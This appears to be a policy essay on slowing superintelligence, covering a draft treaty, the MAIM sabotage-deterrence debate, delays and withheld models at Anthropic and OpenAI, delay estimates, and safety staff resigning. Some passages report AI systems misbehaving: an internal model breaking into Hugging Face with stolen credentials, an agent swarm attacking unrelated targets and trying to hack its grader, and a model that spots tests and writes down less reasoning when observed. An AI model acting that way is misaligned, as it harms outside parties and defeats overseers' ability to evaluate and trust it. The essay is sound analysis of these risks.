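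Scrapping the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would extend this delay to perhaps a decade or more. The authors decided against it because people would lose the benefits of current AI. They mention three less drastic options: switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, locks that stop new chips from working unless several members keep approving their use, and important data centres placed in third countries, which could confiscate them if a member withdrew.

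### Deterrence by sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will threaten to sabotage one another's projects even without a treaty. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to dominance could secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. If every state expected this, none would seek dominance. The fear of attack would also give rivals a reason to accept inspections.

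MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) accepts that states would respond to a rival building superintelligence, but doubts that threatening to attack the project would work. MAIM's main red line is many AIs doing AI research without people. Companies automate research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses that line, and a foreign government would struggle to see how far they had got. The threat of attack is supposed to secure access for inspectors, but a state needs inspectors to know when to carry it out.

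Sabotage may also only delay a project, since developers can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI would set the threshold earlier, at advanced chip factories or large data centres. It published its own treaty seven months later, so it had a rival plan to promote, but the objections don't depend on that plan.

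Researchers at RAND add that stopping voluntarily costs a state much the same as being sabotaged, since it loses its programme either way. Let *G* be what the state would gain from success, *q* the chance that sabotage prevents it, and *K* any extra loss it would suffer from an attack. The threat deters the state only if

q · K > (1 − q) · G

If *K* is zero, the state might as well try whenever sabotage has any chance of failing. If sabotage works nine times in ten, *K* must be at least a ninth of *G* to deter it, and *G* may be world domination. Deterring a determined rival would therefore require threatening much more than its data centres.

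In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival altogether. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. If it protected its project and refused to negotiate, others would at least know its intentions. They also argue that vague red lines can still deter, since no country has brought down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

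The argument about vague red lines is fair, but the power grid is a poor comparison because an attack on it is obvious within minutes, while progress in an AI laboratory is not. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, and that spies may miss a new algorithm. The success of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that cost much less than its American rivals, surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025. A government might also think a rival's chips were for building superintelligence when they were for a national cloud service, and attack. Because each side would know that the other might make this mistake, both would have a reason to strike first.

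Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, and their proposal includes talks and inspections to reduce the problem. The two plans are also more alike than the dispute makes them seem, since Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to agreements with real enforcement, and the draft treaty also depends on threats of sabotage.

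In practice, the treaty would change what happens after a false alarm. Suppose one in 1,000 large data centres hides a forbidden project, and surveillance detects it but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. That would produce about ten false alarms for the one real case. Under the treaty, each false alarm should lead to questions and, unless the council blocks it, an inspection, whereas without a treaty it could lead to sabotage.

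Protection against sabotage could make the standoff more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects become hard to hack or infiltrate, only missile threats will remain. This is a problem for the proposal by Frelinger and Mueller in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Resilience would make a surprise attack less tempting, but it would also make a dangerous project harder to stop. Mazarr, also at RAND, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. That combination makes more sense, though the restraint would again need some form of verification.

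### Could the halt come later, or cost less?

The draft treaty conflicts with Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and pause late. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, so a government that waits for the right moment may miss it. Once a dangerous model exists, regulators must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. Waiting also spreads chips more widely and gives governments time to build secret data centres. Most of this argument has become stronger since 2025, which is awkward for Scher and colleagues because the easier conditions for which they designed their agreement are disappearing.

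They also consider less demanding plans. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be long enough to make superintelligence safe. AI systems might speed up safety research, but early ones may not be capable enough, and more capable ones may not be trustworthy. Better defences against AI attacks would help, but some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always be easier to launch than to stop. These are reasons a less demanding plan could fail, but they don't show that it would fail more often than a treaty that needs the lasting cooperation of two rivals. The authors don't estimate either probability.

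They partly answer this by dividing their plan into stages. The United States and China would begin with hotlines, a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, and exchanges of information about data centres. They would then give notice of large training runs and test methods of verification before accepting any limits. These early steps would take little effort and would be useful even if the full agreement never followed.

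It is less clear how the restrictions would end. The commentary suggests lifting them once safety researchers have had years of success and agree on methods that work for superintelligence, and once there are strong controls on misuse. The treaty itself includes none of these conditions, has unlimited duration, and provides only for a review every three years. Ending it would require the consent of both council members, so either could keep the ban in force as long as the other remained a member.

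### The price of enforcement

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, hurt companies and financial markets, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets. Exceptions for narrow systems would preserve some useful AI, and people could keep using the models they already have. Leaks are harder to avoid because Chinese inspectors would examine the code and data of American training runs, and Americans would do the same in China. The rules forbid inspectors to take data away, but an engineer among them could still remember a clever method.

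Governments could also abuse the agreement, as its authors concede. It concentrates AI hardware in places the state can watch, and it creates lists of researchers whom officials may question about their work. The penalties may need to be severe, and a footnote suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Researchers could ask the technical body to clarify what is forbidden, but the draft gives them no international court in which to challenge a punishment. A government that wanted to silence a scientist could claim that the scientist's work was too close to what the agreement forbids.

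The technical body would also have to pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. Smaller countries would thus give two foreign powers a register of their most important computers, updated every 90 days. The draft requires inspectors to protect secrets and recommends narrow powers and transparency, but the two governments with the most to gain from the information would also supervise the people who handle it.

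In reply, the authors argue that the present course is far more likely to lead to tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious argument if such a machine could be controlled, but it is odd coming from MIRI, which thinks that a superintelligence built with present methods would obey nobody. When MIRI's Malo Bourgon made a similar point to Clearer Thinking about the power such a machine would give its owner, he first set aside the question of whether anyone could control it. Someone who doubts that anyone could would have to justify accepting surveillance by the risk of extinction.

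How intrusive the surveillance became would depend mostly on how many chips algorithms needed to produce a dangerous model. While that takes thousands of chips, inspectors can concentrate on data centres and leave homes alone. If one chip were enough, governments would have to either abandon the ban or monitor personal computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their treaty would restrict research partly to prevent that choice from arising. Thousands of researchers would lose some of their freedom to protect everyone else's, but if they made progress in secret anyway, everyone's freedom could still be lost.

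## AI companies that delay or withhold their own models

A company can hold back its own model at any time, without waiting for governments to negotiate a treaty, which may take years. Anthropic did so in the summer of 2022. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the company had just trained Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Dario Amodei had seen. He kept it for internal testing because he feared that releasing it would start a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei later said he suspected it was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". It gave him credibility with many people in AI safety, who took it as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money.

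The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026 and replaced it with published goals on which it grades itself. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has similarly allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

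Kaplan's reason is the race objection applied to a company. It is reasonable, but it would justify abandoning almost any unilateral promise that became hard to keep.

### Withholding Mythos from the public

Anthropic's best-known act of restraint was holding back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026. The public learned of the model from a leak, which Zvi Mowshowitz covered in *AI #162*. Mythos had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #163* that in April Anthropic gave cybersecurity companies access to it through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair the world's most important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with strong safeguards, to the public in June, shortly before the government temporarily forced it offline.

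According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. The wait gave defenders about two months to fix their software, which would have helped them even if no other company had held anything back. This is the best evidence that a single developer's restraint can achieve something. But it worked because the danger came from people who might misuse the model, and Anthropic could choose who used it. A superintelligence that lacked benevolent motivation would itself be the danger, so choosing its users carefully would help much less.

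A company can launch a model without releasing it to the public. Mythos was already acting on the world through Anthropic's partners, and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies. *When AI builds itself*, a June report from Anthropic, describes the company's progress towards AI that improves itself. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the report might matter more than Anthropic's dispute with the government that month. Even without a public release, a system without benevolent motivation that worked on its successor could hide flaws in the code or try to pass on its own goals.

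An unreleased model can do harm outside the company that built it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says it was an internal model. A ban on public release would therefore not have prevented the break-in.

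### Amodei's two essays

The Hugging Face break-in was one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for wanting to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading its performance. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His other reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it helps build the next generation of AI.

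Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are much more informative, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Agar objects that waiting also delays safety research, and Amodei's argument answers this better than a call to stop regardless of capability would.

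Under his plan, AI companies would first give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow it down. Any slowdown depended on other companies or governments.

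Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the use of AI to improve AI and the overall pace of progress. He also announced several steps that Anthropic was taking alone, which appear below with the earlier restriction on Mythos.

| Step | What stops | What continues |
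|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Mythos, from April | Public access, until June | Use by Anthropic and selected security companies |
| Delay in pretraining the next model, from November to January | One large training run | Smaller-scale research, and sales of existing models |
| Pause in general release | Public access to new frontier models | Use inside the company, and sales of existing models |
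| 14-day wait after training a frontier model | Use of that model to make future models more capable | Safety, alignment and security work with it, and all research with older models |

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its latest AI model over safety concerns, though no safety incident prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is moving technical staff to safety work and building computing systems that better protect its models from theft.

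Only the 14-day wait directly restricts what a finished model may do inside the company. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Postponing internal deployment is closer to refusing to launch a model than withholding it from customers is, but like the 14-day wait, it is temporary.

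Outsiders can hardly check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research during the 14 days, which is often unclear because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Tech Trenches still believes the delay is real, because Anthropic had listed it among the risks to investors in October, in a document where a false statement could bring legal penalties.

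Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build it safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong. The objection matters because a promise to stop protects people only if the company can discover the danger in time. If a superintelligence hid its motives, Anthropic would see no reason to stop.

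### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimates that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland says the group's model of AI progress produced this estimate, which he thinks is slightly too low. The group favours putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

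The group uses its model to project how much later certain milestones would arrive if a company or government adopted a given measure. Because the inputs are very uncertain, the model produces a wide range of possible delays, and the published figure is the middle of that range. For the training delay, the crucial assumption is that research and development continue during the delay, so researchers keep improving their methods with existing models and the run that starts in January benefits.

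A simplified calculation, which is not the group's own, shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. Suppose that the delayed model would speed up research by a share *u* compared with existing models. If it arrives *d* days late, the company loses roughly

u · d

days of progress. With a delay of 42 days, a speed-up of 6 per cent gives a loss of about 2.5 days, in line with the group's estimate. If the speed-up were 25 per cent, the loss would be ten days, and at 50 per cent it would be three weeks. There is some reason to expect more than 6 per cent. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. But the loss would reach the full six weeks only if this one model doubled the speed of research.

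The 14-day wait looks like the smaller concession, but Lifland expects it to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, because it would apply to each new model. His figures for two milestones are these:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

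Amodei recommends the longer period for a future law. The estimates for that period assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model, which Lifland calls generous. A company that could use each small update immediately would lose less time. In both rows, the delay to the later milestone is roughly twice the delay to the earlier one, as one would expect if each generation of AI must wait before helping build the next.

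None of these figures measures how much safer the models become. Anthropic says that the extra time let it find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. If moving staff to security makes the next model harder to steal, the delay is worth more than two or three days, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. But fixing software is much easier than finding out whether a superintelligence cares about people. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years.

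Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by falling six weeks behind. If Lifland is right, however, Anthropic's research falls behind by only a few days, so the delay does little to endanger its lead or to help the world. The commercial cost may be higher, because customers buy the best model available and Anthropic will have its next one later.

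### What happens when one company slows down

A delay by one developer also has a limit that has nothing to do with how well it uses the time. If the leader would have reached a dangerous capability *L* days before anyone else and postpones it by *D* days, the world gains at most

min(D, L)

days, assuming that the others carry on at the same speed. With a lead of 90 days, a delay of three days gains three, but a delay of a year still gains only 90. After that, the world's safety depends on the next company. Followers that learn from the leader may slow down too, which would lengthen *L*. ChinaTalk also doubts that all the revenue American companies lost by waiting would go to Chinese ones.

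The formula leaves out any influence the leader has on the others. Amodei's main argument for staying at the frontier is a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and competitors copy it to attract talent and customers. He asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

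Some evidence suggests that competitors follow. After Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released similar policies. When the first essay appeared, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. OpenAI later published figures on how well successive models predict text, a measure called perplexity, and suggested using it to track and pace progress. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI called on other companies to publish their own figures.

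These practices make a company easier to observe but don't require it to stop anything, and they are weaker than they sound. According to Mowshowitz, evaluators haven't received the same level of access as employees, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects Amodei's comparison with supervisors inside banks, who are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators can usefully tell the public when a company has broken a promise, but they can't force it to comply.

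OpenAI has also held models back, with mixed results. It paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it. Under the broad position, that uncertainty would have been enough reason to refuse if Astra had been a superintelligence. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. In November, however, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google released a new Gemini model.

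Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports a pause only if other companies and countries join. He also backed Amodei's first essay, as did Altman and Elon Musk, though *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) describes him as more cautious than the other two. A conditional promise protects a careful company from losing its position to a careless one, but it takes effect only if every other company agrees. If five companies each had an independent 80 per cent chance of joining, the chance of all five joining would be 33 per cent. Tech Trenches said Anthropic would never have to keep an earlier pledge with the same condition, because at least one rival would always refuse.

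A condition that didn't require unanimity would be easier to meet. For example, companies could agree to pause once those with most of the world's AI chips had joined. They would still need a way to check on each other, and some forms of agreement between American competitors would need an exemption from antitrust law. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Chinese state media called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back. For now, these obstacles give companies a good excuse for not meeting one another's conditions.

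Critics disagree about what is wrong with Anthropic's restraint. Karpf thinks that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares AI companies to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the six-week delay. The rise is weak evidence of investors' views, because index funds had to buy the shares at the close that day, but it gives little reason to think that investors saw the delay as a great sacrifice.

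Mowshowitz and Lifland take Amodei's concern seriously but want much more. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead a race to the top, and that by its own account it could set an example from second place. That would reduce the pressure on others, though perhaps also the attention they gave Anthropic. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound everyone. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to a pause only because of competitors or considers the benefits worth the risk even without a race.

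Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, resuming slowly if the talks fail. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than follow Amodei's idea of blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. Nobody can yet assess a model's risks reliably, so he expects every decision to block one to be a contested judgement. The cap is attractive when the concern is whether a machine cares about people, because an inspector can count chips more easily than judge a safety argument.

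### Staff who refuse

Individual employees can refuse to take part even when their company doesn't. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that the industry was gambling with people's lives and that many of those building AI privately believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10 per cent. Joe Benton also announced that he had left an Anthropic safety team to hold AI companies to account. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned too. That month Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

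Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* quotes Benton on the dilemma facing the colleagues he left behind. He said many safety researchers feel their companies are caught in a race. If they stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm. A cautious company faces the same dilemma, but the effect of one person's resignation depends on their job. When someone who makes models more capable leaves, progress slows slightly until the company finds a replacement, but when a safety researcher leaves, the company may build the same model with less safety work. Bengio's appeal is addressed to the people whose departure is most likely to reduce safety work in this way.

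Concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers led the company to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports the case for staying. Outsiders would have had trouble raising those concerns in time, because they rarely see a model before its release. But Mowshowitz's *AI #189* reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees in early October, and whatever the reasons, staff who rely on inside influence can lose it suddenly. Safety employees' presence may also reassure the public more than their power over decisions justifies.

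People who leave can speak more freely and no longer lend their former employer credibility. Alberto credits Coxon's resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream, and Amodei's first essay appeared within days of it. According to Infobae, the essay repeats Coxon's diagnosis point by point without naming him. The resignation may not have caused the essay, since Amodei had signed a staff letter on the same subject in July. But a well-publicised departure can plausibly do more than one person could by staying at a large company, at least while such departures are rare enough to make news.

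That July letter is the largest collective action by AI company staff so far. It had 1,224 signatories, and Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

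A refusal to work would be a much stronger step. If Scher and colleagues are right, only a few hundred of the leading companies' technical staff are critical. A company can replace one researcher who leaves over a dangerous model, but it would struggle to replace a hundred critical ones at once. If critical researchers at several companies refused together, they would also avoid the main weakness of a pause by one company, because no competitor could hire them and carry on.
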